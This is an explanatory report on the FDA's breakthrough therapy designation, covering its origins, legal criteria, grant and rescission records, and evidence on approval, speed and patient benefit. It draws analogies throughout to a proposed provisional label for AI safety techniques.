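# Could AI safety techniques be given a provisional "breakthrough" label? What the FDA's breakthrough therapy designation shows

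## What is a breakthrough therapy, and what would the AI equivalent be?

Breakthrough therapy designation is a status that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can give to a drug that is still being tested. Congress created it in 2012. A drug qualifies if it treats a serious condition and early results in patients suggest that it may be substantially better than existing treatment. The drug's developer, called the sponsor, then gets earlier and closer help from FDA staff in planning the remaining trials. The sponsor still can't sell the drug without FDA approval, and the FDA can withdraw the designation if later results are disappointing.

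Like these drugs, AI safety methods often show good early results before anyone knows whether they will hold up in harder tests or everyday use. A provisional, revocable label modelled on the FDA's could direct money and expert attention to the best candidates, but it could also convince people that an unproven method works. Much depends on how the label is designed, and the FDA's label makes little sense without the sequence of trials it belongs to.

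### From first trial to approval

Before a drug goes on sale, its sponsor normally tests it in people in three phases. *Step 3*, an FDA guide for patients, gives their typical sizes and lengths. Phase 1 takes several months and involves 20 to 100 people, who may be healthy volunteers, though cancer drugs are tested in people with cancer from the start. Researchers mainly want to learn how much of the drug the body can tolerate, but they also get early hints of whether it works. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred people with the disease and lasts up to two years. It provides more safety data and helps researchers design the next trial, but the FDA says trials of this size cannot show whether a drug will benefit patients. Showing that requires phase 3, which involves 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. Phase 3 also reveals side effects that are too rare or too slow to appear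 in smaller trials.

Most drugs drop out during clinical trials. By the FDA's rough figures, about 70% pass from phase 1 to phase 2, a third of those go on to phase 3, and 25 to 30% of those get any further. Together, these rates mean that only six or seven drugs in a hundred make it from the first human trial to the end of phase 3. This estimate may be too low, because other studies put the chance of getting from phase 1 to approval at roughly 10 to 14%. *Special FDA designations for drug development* (Michaeli, Michaeli and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on the FDA's special programmes, cites these studies. The evidence for a breakthrough designation generally comes from phase 1 or 2, when it is still uncertain whether a drug works, even if its early results are good.

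A trial's endpoint is the outcome it measures. The most direct endpoints are whether patients feel better, function better or live longer. These can take years to observe, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, which they expect to predict the outcome they care about. The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* gives the example of blood pressure and stroke. Many trials of different drugs have shown that lowering systolic blood pressure reduces the risk of stroke, so a new trial can measure blood pressure alone, which takes fewer patients and less time.

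Few surrogates have as much evidence behind them as blood pressure, which the FDA calls a "validated" surrogate. The FDA has a weaker grade, "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, for measures with a good biological or epidemiological rationale but too little trial data. In cancer, the usual surrogates are tumour shrinkage and the time before the disease gets worse. Michaeli and colleagues cite an estimate that measuring tumour response shortens a trial by 19 months. The risk is that a tumour can shrink without the patient living any longer.

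Approval is the FDA's permission to market a drug for a stated use, given after its staff review the full data and judge that the benefits outweigh the risks. The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled trials. A well-controlled trial lets researchers distinguish the drug's effect from the placebo effect, biased observation, and changes in the disease that would have happened anyway. For decades the FDA took the law to require at least two such trials, the second to check that the first result was not a fluke.

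The FDA is now relaxing that standard. In February, the Associated Press reported in *FDA Will Drop Two-Study Requirement for New Drug Approvals* (2026) that the agency's leaders would make one trial the default. Roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs in the previous five years had already been approved on the basis of a single study, so the change was smaller than it sounds. Draft guidance issued in June calls for one particularly persuasive trial, backed by confirmatory evidence from elsewhere, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The trial should have a representative group of patients, a control group on current standard care and an endpoint that matters clinically. Even the relaxed standard requires much stronger evidence than a breakthrough designation does.

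### Why Congress created the designation

The idea came from cancer medicine. Around 2010, some new drugs aimed at specific molecular faults in tumours were producing response rates that oncologists had rarely seen. Michael McCaughan's history of the law, written shortly after it passed, starts with a talk by Richard Pazdur, then head of the FDA's office for cancer drugs. Pazdur complained that companies with a "home run" were still running standard trials. He argued that if 60 or 70% of patients respond to a drug, it is ridiculous to design a trial around a two-month gain in survival. He said sponsors should instead run a small randomised trial early and look for a very large effect.

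Zelboraf, a melanoma drug from the company Genentech, made the problem concrete. It reached approval in near-record time, yet some patient advocates objected that its trials were needlessly large and had left too many people in the control group on a plainly worse treatment. In November 2011 a working group that included Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, proposed a trial of about 120 to 150 patients for drugs with large early effects. (Genentech's comment was that this design would probably have made Zelboraf's trials smaller and cheaper, but no faster.)

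Three senators turned the idea into a bill the following March. In the press release, *Bennet, Hatch and Burr Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Bring Breakthrough Treatments* (2012), Senator Michael Bennet spoke of getting "home-run treatments" to patients sooner while keeping the level of safety and efficacy they expect. The bill became section 902 of the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act, which took effect in July 2012. The FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the programme lists what the section requires of the agency, where appropriate: meetings throughout development, timely advice, a project lead who works across scientific disciplines, the involvement of senior managers, and trial designs that expose as few patients as possible to a less effective treatment.

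The biotechnology industry's trade association wanted a more radical change called "progressive approval", which would have let companies start selling exceptional drugs after phase 2. McCaughan recounts that this proposal failed because it was hard to build consensus behind anything that looked like a change in the FDA's standard of evidence. The breakthrough provision did not change that standard, and it passed without incident. McCaughan doubted that it needed to be a law, since the FDA seemed willing to give promising drugs this kind of attention anyway. But section 902 did add a formal status with a striking name, which he expected start-ups to want as a badge to show investors.

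### Four programmes that are easy to confuse

The designation is one of four FDA programmes for speeding up drugs for serious conditions. The FDA concedes in *Fast Track, Breakthrough Therapy, Accelerated Approval, Priority Review* that people mix them up because all their names imply speed. The table below follows the FDA's comparison in *Expedited Programs for Serious Conditions* (2014).

| Programme | Evidence needed | What it confers |
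|---|---|---|
| Fast track | Laboratory or clinical data showing that the drug could meet an unmet medical need | More frequent contact with the FDA; the sponsor may submit its application in parts |
| Breakthrough therapy | Early results in patients suggesting a substantial improvement over available treatment | Everything in fast track, plus intensive guidance from as early as phase 1 and the involvement of senior FDA managers |
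| Priority review | A complete application for a drug that would, if approved, be significantly safer or more effective | A target of six months for the FDA's decision, where the standard is ten |
| Accelerated approval | An effect on a surrogate endpoint, or on another early measure, that is reasonably likely to predict benefit | Permission to sell the drug, usually with further trials to confirm the benefit |

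Of the four programmes, only accelerated approval puts a drug on the market. The other three change how much help a sponsor gets or how quickly the FDA reads its application. One drug can go through several of them, which makes them easier to confuse. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* counted 157 uses of breakthrough-designated drugs that the FDA had approved by the end of 2023, 52 of them through accelerated approval. So some "breakthrough" drugs have reached patients on the strength of a stand-in measure, but because of accelerated approval rather than the designation.

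A drug that has the designation but no approval is still experimental. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Therapy Designations to AbbVie's Temab-A* (Feldman, 2026) describes a recent case. In October 2026 AbbVie announced two designations for its cancer drug Temab-A, one in colorectal cancer and one in lung cancer. They were based largely on the drug's first trial in humans. Among the 122 patients with colorectal cancer in that trial, 15.6% responded. Median survival was 10.4 months, and 3% of patients died from causes related to the treatment.

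The designation is based on a comparison with whatever else a patient could get, so the results behind it can be weaker than the word "breakthrough" may suggest. The colorectal designation covers people whose cancer has already been treated with several standard drugs. For them, a modest response rate may be a large improvement, though it may also turn out not to be one, and no regulator has approved Temab-A. The FDA warned in its 2014 guidance that not every designated drug will prove to have the advantage its early results suggested.

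### The same idea applied to AI safety

An AI safety technique is a method for making AI systems less likely to cause harm. One technique is to train a model (the program behind a product such as a chatbot) on dangerous requests paired with refusals, so that it learns to refuse such requests in general. Another is to build a tool that checks the model's internal activity for signs of deception as it works. A third is a misuse filter, a separate program that checks users' requests and blocks dangerous ones, such as requests for help making a weapon.

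Under the proposal, a trusted body would examine the early evidence for a safety technique and, if it was good enough, give the technique a public label for a stated purpose, which it could later withdraw. As with drugs, the label would bring attention and perhaps practical help, but it would not authorise anyone to release anything. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a much bigger step, approval regulation, under which a firm could not legally market an advanced AI system without a regulator's consent.

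A label like this could apply to a technique, a model or a company, and the choice matters a great deal because each involves a different claim. Saying that a filter blocked most weapons requests in early tests is a narrow claim about one technique. Calling a chatbot safe is a broader claim that covers everything its makers put into it and every use people find for it. Saying that a company manages risk well is a claim about its staff and procedures, and a company with excellent procedures can still build an unsafe model.

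Certificates for companies and for finished systems already exist. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, requires a company to assign responsibility for its AI, assess risks, document decisions and respond to problems. Private bodies audit companies against it, and the policy institute CEPA notes that Google, Microsoft and the cloud company AWS all hold certificates for part of what they do. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Trusted AI* certificate covers a single AI application for defined uses. *Towards the Certification of AI based Systems* (Denzel, 2024) described a scheme, then still in development, that uses technical methods to show that a system complies, but certifies the system rather than the methods.

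None of these schemes gives a technique a status of its own. These are only three examples, so another body may run or have proposed one that does. Such a scheme would be early by the standards of other fields. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, found that certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature in the sectors it examined. The unit still wanted discussion of certification to start early, and a provisional label claims less than a certificate.

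Labelling an AI safety technique is difficult because hardly anyone outside a laboratory uses one on its own. People use a chatbot that has the technique built into it. A patient, by contrast, receives the drug that the FDA designated, for a use that the designation names. Temab-A, for example, is designated for colorectal cancer in combination with a second drug and for lung cancer on its own. Neither designation covers AbbVie's trials in pancreatic and ovarian cancer.

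Suppose a developer truthfully announces that it has added a misuse filter labelled a "breakthrough" to its chatbot. Many customers will take this to mean that the chatbot is safe. But the developer may have loosened the filter's settings because it kept blocking harmless questions, and the early tests may have used an older model. Even an effective filter for weapons requests does nothing about bad medical advice. A careful reader could spot these gaps, but experiments that Michaeli and colleagues review found that the word "breakthrough" by itself raises people's confidence in a drug.

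Feldman's report on Temab-A mentions that the two new designations brought AbbVie's total for drugs of that type to four. The total gives some idea of what the company has in development, but two of the four designations are for Temab-A, and the total does not show that any of the drugs works. An AI developer with four labelled techniques could publish a similar total, and most people would see it as a safety record.

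## How does a drug gain the designation, and how does it lose it?

The FDA designates a drug for one use at a time, which is why AbbVie needed two decisions for Temab-A. Each use requires its own request, and every request must meet the same test, which Congress set in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. More requests fail than succeed. A drug that passes must keep meeting the test as new results come in and other drugs reach the market.

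### The legal test

To qualify, a drug must treat a "serious or life-threatening" disease, and the improvement must appear on at least one "clinically significant" endpoint. A drug that helps only with a minor aspect of a serious disease will therefore usually not qualify.

The sponsor also needs "preliminary clinical evidence", meaning early evidence from patients. Laboratory results alone are not normally enough, but the sponsor need not have finished testing the drug. The FDA's *Considerations for Rescinding Breakthrough Therapy Designation* (2022) notes that early evidence can include a robust measure of what the drug does in the body, even if nobody yet knows how much better patients will feel.

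This evidence must indicate that the drug "may demonstrate substantial improvement over existing therapies". "May demonstrate" is lenient, because the sponsor has to show only a good prospect of improvement. "Substantial" is stricter, but Congress set no numerical threshold, so FDA staff decide case by case whether an effect is large enough.

A lot depends on what counts as an existing therapy. Normally the FDA counts only treatments that it has approved for the same use and that still matter to standard care, but it makes exceptions for unapproved treatments with compelling evidence. A drug with accelerated approval generally doesn't count until further trials have confirmed its benefit. A rival drug that has only a breakthrough designation doesn't count, as the FDA explains in its answers to sponsors' questions. Several drugs for the same disease can therefore hold the designation at once,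 even though nobody has compared them with each other.

### From request to decision

The sponsor has to ask for the designation, though FDA staff sometimes suggest doing so. The sponsor can apply once it has filed an investigational new drug application, which a company submits before testing a drug in people. The FDA encourages sponsors to apply by the end of phase 2, before they start the main trials, because much of the help is advice on designing those trials.

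A sponsor that is unsure of its chances can first ask the FDA for informal, nonbinding advice. It fills in a template and holds a teleconference with FDA staff, who tell it whether a request looks appropriate, premature or unlikely to meet the criteria. Once the sponsor files a formal request, the FDA has 60 days to reply.

The request goes to the review division that handles the disease. At the FDA's drug centre, which receives most requests, the division first checks that the supporting trials are not under a clinical hold (an FDA order to stop or delay a trial), that the condition is serious, and that the data are complete enough to review. If the request passes, the division examines the evidence in full and reaches a provisional decision.

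The Medical Policy and Program Review Council, a group of senior officials, then reviews that decision. Its main job is to compare decisions across divisions and keep the standard roughly the same, because specialists in skin disease and specialists in psychiatry could easily disagree about what "substantial" means. It also discusses new policy questions that a request raises.

If the FDA grants the request, the sponsor gets the help that Congress prescribed in 2012 and becomes eligible for a faster review. How much the sponsor benefits depends partly on when the designation is granted. FDA staff looked at 28 drugs that gained the designation in 2017–2019 and were approved by the end of 2022. For 11 of them, the sponsor applied for approval within a year of the designation, so there can't have been much of the trial programme left to improve.

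### What the FDA accepts and what it refuses

Those 28 drugs come from a study in which FDA staff examined all 240 non-cancer requests that their own drug centre granted or denied from 2017 through 2019. They left out cancer because cancer trials tend to use similar endpoints, and they wanted to see how the agency applied its test to more varied evidence.

The centre granted 93 of the 240 requests, or 39%. It granted 47% of requests where patients had no approved therapy and 28% where they had one. Requests for rare-disease drugs also succeeded more often than others. The rate was highest, at 56%, for rare diseases with no approved therapy. For common diseases with an approved therapy, it was 23%.

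The researchers did not try to establish what caused these differences, but the legal test makes them unsurprising. When patients have no other treatment, almost any clear benefit is a large improvement. In six of the grants, reviewers accepted an effect they considered fairly small, partly because no other therapy was available. A similar rule for AI would make a label easiest to win in the areas where safety techniques are weakest.

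The evidence behind the grants was often better than "preliminary" implies. For 76% of them, it included at least one randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to the drug or a comparison group. Most of those trials were also blinded, so patients, researchers or both did not know who was receiving which treatment. The most advanced trial was in phase 2 for 50 of the 93 grants and already in phase 3 for 15.

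These figures exclude cancer drugs, which account for many of the designations, so they may not hold for breakthrough drugs as a whole. An earlier FDA analysis, which included cancer and covered the programme's first four years, found that most requests relied on a single phase 1 or 2 trial. Some of the evidence for non-cancer drugs was very weak. A third of those grants had no reported test of statistical significance, which checks whether chance alone could easily have produced the result. Most of these were for rare diseases, and often fewer than ten patients had taken the drug. For one very rare disease, the supporting evidence included data on one patient treated outside a trial and limited information about another.

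The senior council did not review 61 of the 147 refused requests, because they clearly did not fit the criteria. The table gives the reasons for the other 86 refusals. Most had more than one reason, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Reason for refusal | Share of the 86 refusals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effect too small or too uncertain | 58% | The benefit wore off over time |
| Inadequate trial design | 53% | The study was too short or lacked a suitable control group |
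| Too few patients or poor data | 38% | The sponsor had no record of patients' history before treatment |
| Unsuitable endpoint | 33% | Nothing showed that the measure predicted a meaningful benefit |
| Safety | 16% | Patients on the drug had more adverse events than the control group |
| Reliance on analysis devised after the trial | 6% | The analysts knew which patients had received the drug |

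The FDA refused requests about as often for weak effects as for weak trials. A sponsor can therefore report an impressive result and still be refused because the trial was too short or lacked a suitable comparison. Sponsors can reapply after a refusal, and eight of the 93 successful requests were second attempts with new data or a revised description of the use.

### Three grounds for taking it back

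Congress set out how a drug gains the designation but gave no grounds or procedure for removing it, as FDA Law Blog's *Through with Breakthrough* (2022) points out. The FDA filled the gap itself. In guidance from 2014 it argued that breakthrough drugs take up a great deal of staff time, which should go to drugs that still meet the criteria. In June 2022 it published separate draft guidance on rescission, which gives three main grounds:

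- The FDA has approved a different drug for the same need, and the designated drug no longer looks substantially better than what patients can get.
- New data on the designated drug no longer support the original finding.
- The sponsor has stopped developing the drug for that use.

Only the second of these has to involve bad news about the drug itself. Suppose two companies hold designations for a disease with no approved treatment, and the FDA approves one company's drug. The other drug works as well as it did before, but its sponsor now has to show that it may be substantially better than the newly approved one. If the sponsor can't, the drug may lose its designation. Some of the rescissions in the FDA's 2017–2019 study happened for this reason. Under the same rule, an AI label would lapse when a better technique came into ordinary use, even if the developer had done nothing wrong.

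A failed trial doesn't always end the designation either. The FDA gives a failed phase 3 trial and new safety problems as examples of what may justify rescission, but it weighs a failed trial against everything else it knows. A large, randomised, blinded trial with a widely accepted endpoint counts for more than a small or badly run one. If the early data were promising and the later trial had serious flaws, the FDA may leave the designation in place.

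It may do the same when a trial misses its primary endpoint, the main outcome the researchers chose in advance, but shows a favourable trend on another outcome that matters to patients. This is because the legal test requires only preliminary evidence indicating that the drug *may* be a substantial improvement. One disappointing trial can leave that possibility open, especially if the original evidence was strong.

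This is scientifically reasonable, because small or flawed trials can miss real effects. FDA Law Blog assumes that the FDA had rare diseases in mind, where good trials are hard to run. But a sponsor whose trial failed can nearly always point to a secondary result or a flaw in the trial, and the guidance gives that sponsor a reason to argue.

Some companies wanted still more leeway. *Stakeholders ask FDA to be more flexible on rescinding breakthrough drugs designations* (Al-Faruque, 2022) reports that commenters sought exceptions for cases where an alternative treatment becomes available. The article, from a news service for regulatory professionals, mistakenly describes rescission as pulling a drug off the market. Rescission only ends the extra help that comes with the designation.

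The FDA does not appear to have issued a final version of the guidance. This probably makes little difference, because the same three grounds are in the 2014 guidance and the FDA's staff manuals set out the procedure. The review division first sends the sponsor a letter saying that it intends to rescind the designation and why. The sponsor can then submit more data, ask for a meeting, or do both. If the division still isn't persuaded, it sends a second letter withdrawing the designation. At the drug centre, the division must first discuss the rescission with the senior council.

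### What became of two drugs

*FDA Rescinds Two Breakthrough Therapy Designations* (Brennan, March 2019) reports that two companies, Trevena and Tonix, lost the designation because of their trial results. Their drugs had quite different outcomes afterwards.

Trevena was developing oliceridine, an opioid for moderate to severe acute pain. In November 2018 the FDA declined to approve it without more clinical data, partly because too few patients had taken it at the proposed dose to judge its safety. The agency then reviewed the phase 3 results again and decided they were not sufficient to support the designation. Trevena said it did not expect losing the designation to delay its new application. The FDA approved the drug on 7 August 2020, according to Bourdow's *Response to PREA Non-Compliance Letter* (2025), a letter from Trevena to the agency, and it reached the market as Olinvyk. Hospitals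 can give it for short periods to adults who need an intravenous opioid and for whom other treatments are inadequate.

The two decisions are consistent. A useful drug that is not much better than existing treatment can lose the designation and still be approved, as the FDA had essentially said in its 2014 guidance.

Tonix was testing Tonmya, a bedtime tablet placed under the tongue, for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The tablet contained a muscle relaxant that doctors had used for decades. According to the trade publication Fierce Biotech, the drug missed its primary endpoint in the larger group of phase 2 patients, who took a lower dose. Tonix went back over the data from patients on the higher dose and found a better result, and the FDA granted the designation on that basis in December 2016.

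Tonix then ran a phase 3 trial but stopped it in July 2018, when an interim analysis showed too little difference between the drug and a placebo. Five months later the FDA sent a notice of intent to rescind the designation and gave the company 60 days to request a meeting. Tonix requested one in time, but in February 2019 the FDA refused to meet and withdrew the designation without looking at the company's additional data. After Tonix objected, the agency conceded in April that it should have heard the company first, and it restored the designation by cancelling its decision, as Tonix Pharmaceuticals (2019) announced.

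The two sides finally met in August. By November the FDA was still considering the data and had told the company there was no timetable for a decision, according to the company's quarterly results (Tonix Pharmaceuticals, 2019). The drug still had its breakthrough designation, but the FDA's notice that it meant to remove the designation was outstanding. A second phase 3 trial was under way. In February 2020 independent monitors reviewed data from the first half of the patients and found so little sign of an effect that they recommended stopping the trial. Tonix Pharmaceuticals' *Form 10-K*, the annual report it filed the following month, still listed the designation for PTSD.

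By then 15 months had passed since the FDA's notice, and the drug had done badly in two large trials. Some of the delay was the FDA's fault, and a company should have a chance to answer before it loses a valuable status. But Tonix could truthfully call its drug a breakthrough therapy for all but about seven weeks of that time. A similar delay would be worse in AI, because before anyone decided whether to remove a technique's label, developers might have replaced the models it was tested on.

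The industry news service BioWorld later reported that the second trial had failed. In August 2025 the FDA approved the same drug, Tonmya, for fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition. Psychiatric Times' *FDA Approves Tonmya, First Fibromyalgia Medication in 15 Years* (2025) called it a novel form of treatment. The approval does not show that the PTSD designation was justified, because that designation was for a different use.

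### How often it happens, and who tells the public

By June 2026 the FDA had received 1,622 requests for the designation and granted 634, according to *Breakthrough Therapies*, a database run by the patient advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research. That is again 39%, though the 1,622 requests include some that sponsors withdrew or that the FDA had not yet decided.

Rescissions are much rarer. The FDA's *CDER Breakthrough Therapy Designations Withdrawn after Granting or Rescinded by Fiscal Year* lists 45 by the drug centre up to the end of September 2024, with a peak of 11 in fiscal year 2020. Sponsors had given up another 13 designations themselves. The FDA's centre for biological products, which handles vaccines and gene therapies among other things, had rescinded none by the end of September 2025, according to the FDA's *CBER Breakthrough Therapy Designations Withdrawn after Granting or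 Rescinded by Fiscal Year*. That centre deals with far fewer drugs. In fiscal year 2025 it received 27 requests and granted ten, according to the FDA's *CBER Breakthrough Therapy Designation Requests Received by Fiscal Year*.

Following one group of drugs over time gives a better estimate of the risk of losing the designation than dividing these totals, which cover different periods. Of the 93 grants in the FDA's 2017–2019 study, the agency rescinded eight and sponsors withdrew three. One withdrawal made way for a broader designation of the same drug, so ten drugs, or 11%, lost the status. A drug can keep its designation despite poor results, as Tonix's did, so the other 89% did not necessarily work.

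The FDA does not publish a list of drugs that hold the designation, or disclose who has requested it, received it or been turned down. Requests form part of a drug's investigational application, and federal regulations bar the FDA from revealing that such an application exists unless the information is already public. The rule protects companies' plans from their competitors. It also covers failures, so the FDA publishes only yearly totals of rescissions, without drug names or reasons. FDA staff likewise reported only combined figures in their study of the 240 requests.

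The public therefore usually learns about a designation from the company that holds it. Even the Friends of Cancer Research database, the nearest thing to a public register, consists of designations that have been publicly announced. Companies have much more reason to announce a grant than a refusal. They also choose how to present a loss. When the FDA first rescinded Tonix's designation, the company's chief executive said the decision would have "minimum impact" on its future dealings with the agency. When the FDA restored the designation about seven weeks later, the company announced it in the headline of a press release.

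## How often does the early promise hold up?

The FDA approves most of the drugs it designates, and they reach approval faster than they otherwise would. It is less clear that patients do much better on them than on other new drugs. A high approval rate and a short development time don't establish whether the FDA picked the right drugs.

### Approval

By June 2026 the FDA had approved 389 designated products, against 634 designations granted, according to Friends of Cancer Research. That is 61%, but it understates the eventual success rate because the 634 include recent designations for drugs still in trials. A better method is to follow designations from an earlier period, as the investment bank Jefferies did for 2013 to 2022. BioSpace (2025) reported that about 72% of these had led to approval and another 13% were still awaiting a decision. The other 15% had failed, so the final success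 rate for this group should end up between 72% and 85%.

Ordinary drugs do far worse. By the FDA's rough figures, no more than about one in ten drugs that enter phase 2 gets through phase 3. But designated drugs have already done well in patients, and some sponsors are nearly ready to apply for approval when they receive the designation, so these drugs would have beaten the average even without it. A fairer comparison would be with drugs that were refused the designation, but outsiders can't make it because the FDA keeps refusals secret.

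Approval is also not an independent test of the designation, because the FDA grants the status, advises the sponsor on its trials, and then decides whether the results are good enough. Steven Grossman, a policy analyst who writes a blog about the agency, told BioSpace that the high approval rate could mean the FDA is good at spotting promising drugs early, or that it favours the drugs it has already picked, largely without realising it. He suspected some of both. The FDA's advice could also raise the approval rate without making the drugs any better, by steering sponsors towards trials that answer the agency's questions, though that is a legitimate benefit of the programme.

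A drug can also win approval without being a substantial improvement, as the case of oliceridine showed. So even if every approval were correct, the 72% would not mean that 72% of designated drugs were breakthroughs.

An organisation that labelled AI safety techniques and later judged whether they worked would also be assessing its own decisions. Its record would be more convincing if someone else ran the later tests.

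### Speed

Cancer drugs with the breakthrough designation reach the market two to three years sooner than other cancer drugs, according to studies that Michaeli and colleagues review. The designation could have little to do with that gap, because researchers need fewer patients and less time to see that a drug works when its effect is large.

In *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (2026), Chandra, Kao and colleagues tried to isolate the designation's effect. They found that the designation shortened clinical development by 23% and did not worsen drugs' safety record. Their 2022 working paper describes the method in detail. The researchers, one of whom works at the FDA, began with new drugs that the agency approved from 2006 to 2018, sixty of which had the designation.

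They compared the 60 with 23 drugs from the years before the programme began that would probably have earned the designation if it had existed. The 23 resembled the 60 in type, disease area, known safety risks, kind of developer and use of the FDA's other fast programmes. Undesignated drugs from the same years as the 60 wouldn't have been a fair comparison, since the FDA had picked the 60 for their promise.

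Drug development was changing during these years, which could make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading, so the researchers also matched 167 undesignated drugs with 109 similar older ones to measure the general trend. They subtracted the change between those two groups from the change between the designated drugs and their older matches, and treated the remainder as the effect of the designation.

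The result was a 23% cut in the time from the start of phase 3 to the application for approval. A simpler version of the calculation gives a saving of 356 days, compared with an average of 1,458 days. The designation had no effect on how long the FDA then took to review applications, which is reassuring because it isn't meant to affect that. Development of fast track drugs didn't speed up over the same period, although they get most of the same benefits apart from the intensive guidance.

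The safety finding is narrow. Chandra and colleagues counted reports of side effects, relative to the number of prescriptions, in the first two to six months after approval. They found no detectable increase and could rule out a rise of more than 20%, but harms that take years to appear would not show up in that window. The study also covers only drugs that won approval, and it does not measure how well they work.

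The FDA's advice and simpler trials may explain why the designation saved so much time. In late-stage trials, less experienced companies gained most, which fits the idea that the advice supplies knowledge that large companies already have. Designated drugs' phase 3 trials were also 16 percentage points less likely to be randomised and 45 points less likely to be double-blind than the matching would predict, though they were not noticeably smaller.

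Chandra and colleagues defend the simpler trial designs. Advanced tumours rarely shrink by themselves, so if many shrink after treatment, the drug is probably responsible. Patients may also be more willing to join a trial if they know they will get the new drug. Even so, randomisation and blinding protect against error, and a programme that saves time partly by dropping them loses some of that protection.

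The FDA may not be giving up as much as this suggests. Michaeli and colleagues describe a study by Pregelj and colleagues that compared trials begun before a drug received the designation with trials begun afterwards. The designs did not differ significantly, but the later trials were eight months shorter. This suggests that the FDA's quick answers to sponsors may speed development more than easier trials do. The two studies make different comparisons, and neither settles the question.

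There is fairly good evidence that regulators can speed up testing by talking to developers. An AI label could include similar discussions, especially for small research groups that have never designed a demanding evaluation.

### Benefit to patients

Nearly all the research on whether designated drugs work better concerns cancer, and the main studies disagree. Hwang and colleagues published an early comparison in 2018. In *Clinical benefit and cost of breakthrough cancer drugs*, Molto and colleagues scored drugs for solid tumours on four published scales of clinical benefit. The largest study, by Daniel and Thomas Michaeli, compared 355 approved uses of cancer drugs. *Clinical Benefit, Price, and Regulatory Approval of Cancer Drugs* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2024) examined the first four years of China's own breakthrough scheme, which has run since 2020.

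| Study | Approvals compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues, 2018 | 25 designated and 33 other new drugs, US, 2012–2017 | No significant difference in tumour response or in the delay before the cancer worsened |
| Molto and colleagues | 52 drugs for 96 uses, US, 2012–2017 | Designated drugs did better on two of the four scales |
| Michaeli and Michaeli, 2024 | 137 designated and 218 other uses, US, 2012–2022 | Median gain in survival of 4.8 months for designated uses and 3.2 for others |
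| Luo and colleagues | 18 designated and 32 other new drugs, China, 2020–2024 | No significant difference in tumour response or in the delay before the cancer worsened |

Some of the disagreement comes from sample size. In the 2018 study, designated drugs delayed the worsening of cancer by a median of 8.6 months, against 4.0 months for the others. With so few drugs, even a gap that wide could be due to chance, so "no significant difference" does not mean the groups were the same. Tumour response rates were nearly the same, though, at 37% of patients for designated drugs and 39% for the others.

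Luo and colleagues suggest another reason. Their study and the 2018 one included only each drug's first approved use, while the largest study also included later uses. A new cancer drug usually goes first to patients who have run out of other treatments, and it may be harder to tell a very good drug from an ordinary one in people that ill.

In the largest study, more than half of the designated uses rested on trials in which everyone got the drug. Without a comparison group, a trial can't show how much longer the drug made patients live, so the 4.8-month figure covers only the designated uses tested against a comparison group. The study is still the best evidence available, and it points to a real but modest advantage of about a month and a half.

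Evidence from outside the FDA is more favourable. Some countries have independent bodies that rate how much a new drug adds to existing treatments. According to Michaeli and colleagues, Hwang (2020) used these ratings and found that designated drugs were four times as likely as others to be rated as having high therapeutic value. These bodies had no stake in the designation, though they probably relied on many of the same trials as the FDA.

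The FDA chooses drugs for the designation because they may be substantially better, so it is fair to ask whether they are. One critic of the 2018 study dismissed that question, arguing in STAT's *The latest look at FDA's breakthrough designation finds no benefits* that designated drugs "meet the same standards of safety and efficacy" and simply do so faster. That would be a good answer if speed were the programme's only aim.

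For many designated drugs, nobody yet knows whether the early promise holds up, because the trials behind their approval did not measure what patients care about. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies*, which counted only the first approved use of each drug, found that 113 of 157 approvals (72%) relied on surrogate endpoints alone. The FDA required further studies of effectiveness for all 52 of the accelerated approvals in this group, but for only four of the 61 ordinary approvals.

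The FDA reasons that a surrogate used for ordinary approval should already be well validated. The agency publishes a table of surrogates it has accepted or might accept for each disease, but 22 of the 61 approvals used one that the table did not list for the relevant disease. Some of those surrogates may be good, but it will be hard to find out without follow-up studies.

Accelerated approvals allow a more direct check, because later trials are supposed to confirm the benefit. In *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025) found that the odds of withdrawal were about a quarter as high for designated cancer drugs as for others, after adjusting for some differences between them. Counts in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, which covers almost the same approvals, imply that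 roughly 9 of 46 designated uses ended in withdrawal, compared with 15 of 37 others.

This suggests that the designation picks out better drugs, even among those approved on early evidence. But about one in five of these designated uses, all of them already on the market, did not last. Some of those that lasted did so on weak evidence, since confirmatory trials often measure another surrogate instead of survival or quality of life.

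### The case of olaratumab

Soft tissue sarcomas are rare cancers of the body's connective tissues, and doctors have few good treatments for them once they have spread. Eli Lilly developed the drug olaratumab for use with doxorubicin, the standard chemotherapy. In a trial of 133 patients, 66 got both drugs and 67 got doxorubicin alone. Median survival was 26.5 months with olaratumab and 14.7 months without it, according to the FDA's *Olaratumab (LARTRUVO)*.

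The trial's main outcome, according to the article *Olaratumab*, was the time before the cancer worsened, not survival. That time was 6.6 months with the drug and 4.1 without. The difference missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but it counted as a success because the trial's protocol had set the threshold at almost 20%. A lenient threshold is reasonable in a small trial meant to help decide whether a bigger one is worthwhile, but here the results led to approval.

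The FDA gave olaratumab the breakthrough designation and, in October 2016, accelerated approval. It required Lilly to confirm the benefit in another randomised trial, which was already under way and had finished recruiting patients three months earlier.

The second trial was double-blind and had 509 patients in 25 countries. *Effect of Doxorubicin Plus Olaratumab vs Doxorubicin Plus Placebo on Survival* reports a median survival of 20.4 months with olaratumab and 19.7 months with a placebo. The cancer worsened slightly sooner in the olaratumab group, and fewer tumours shrank. BioPharma Dive reported that Lilly stopped promoting the drug and said the results did not support starting new patients on it outside a trial. In April 2019 the company announced that it was withdrawing olaratumab from the market.

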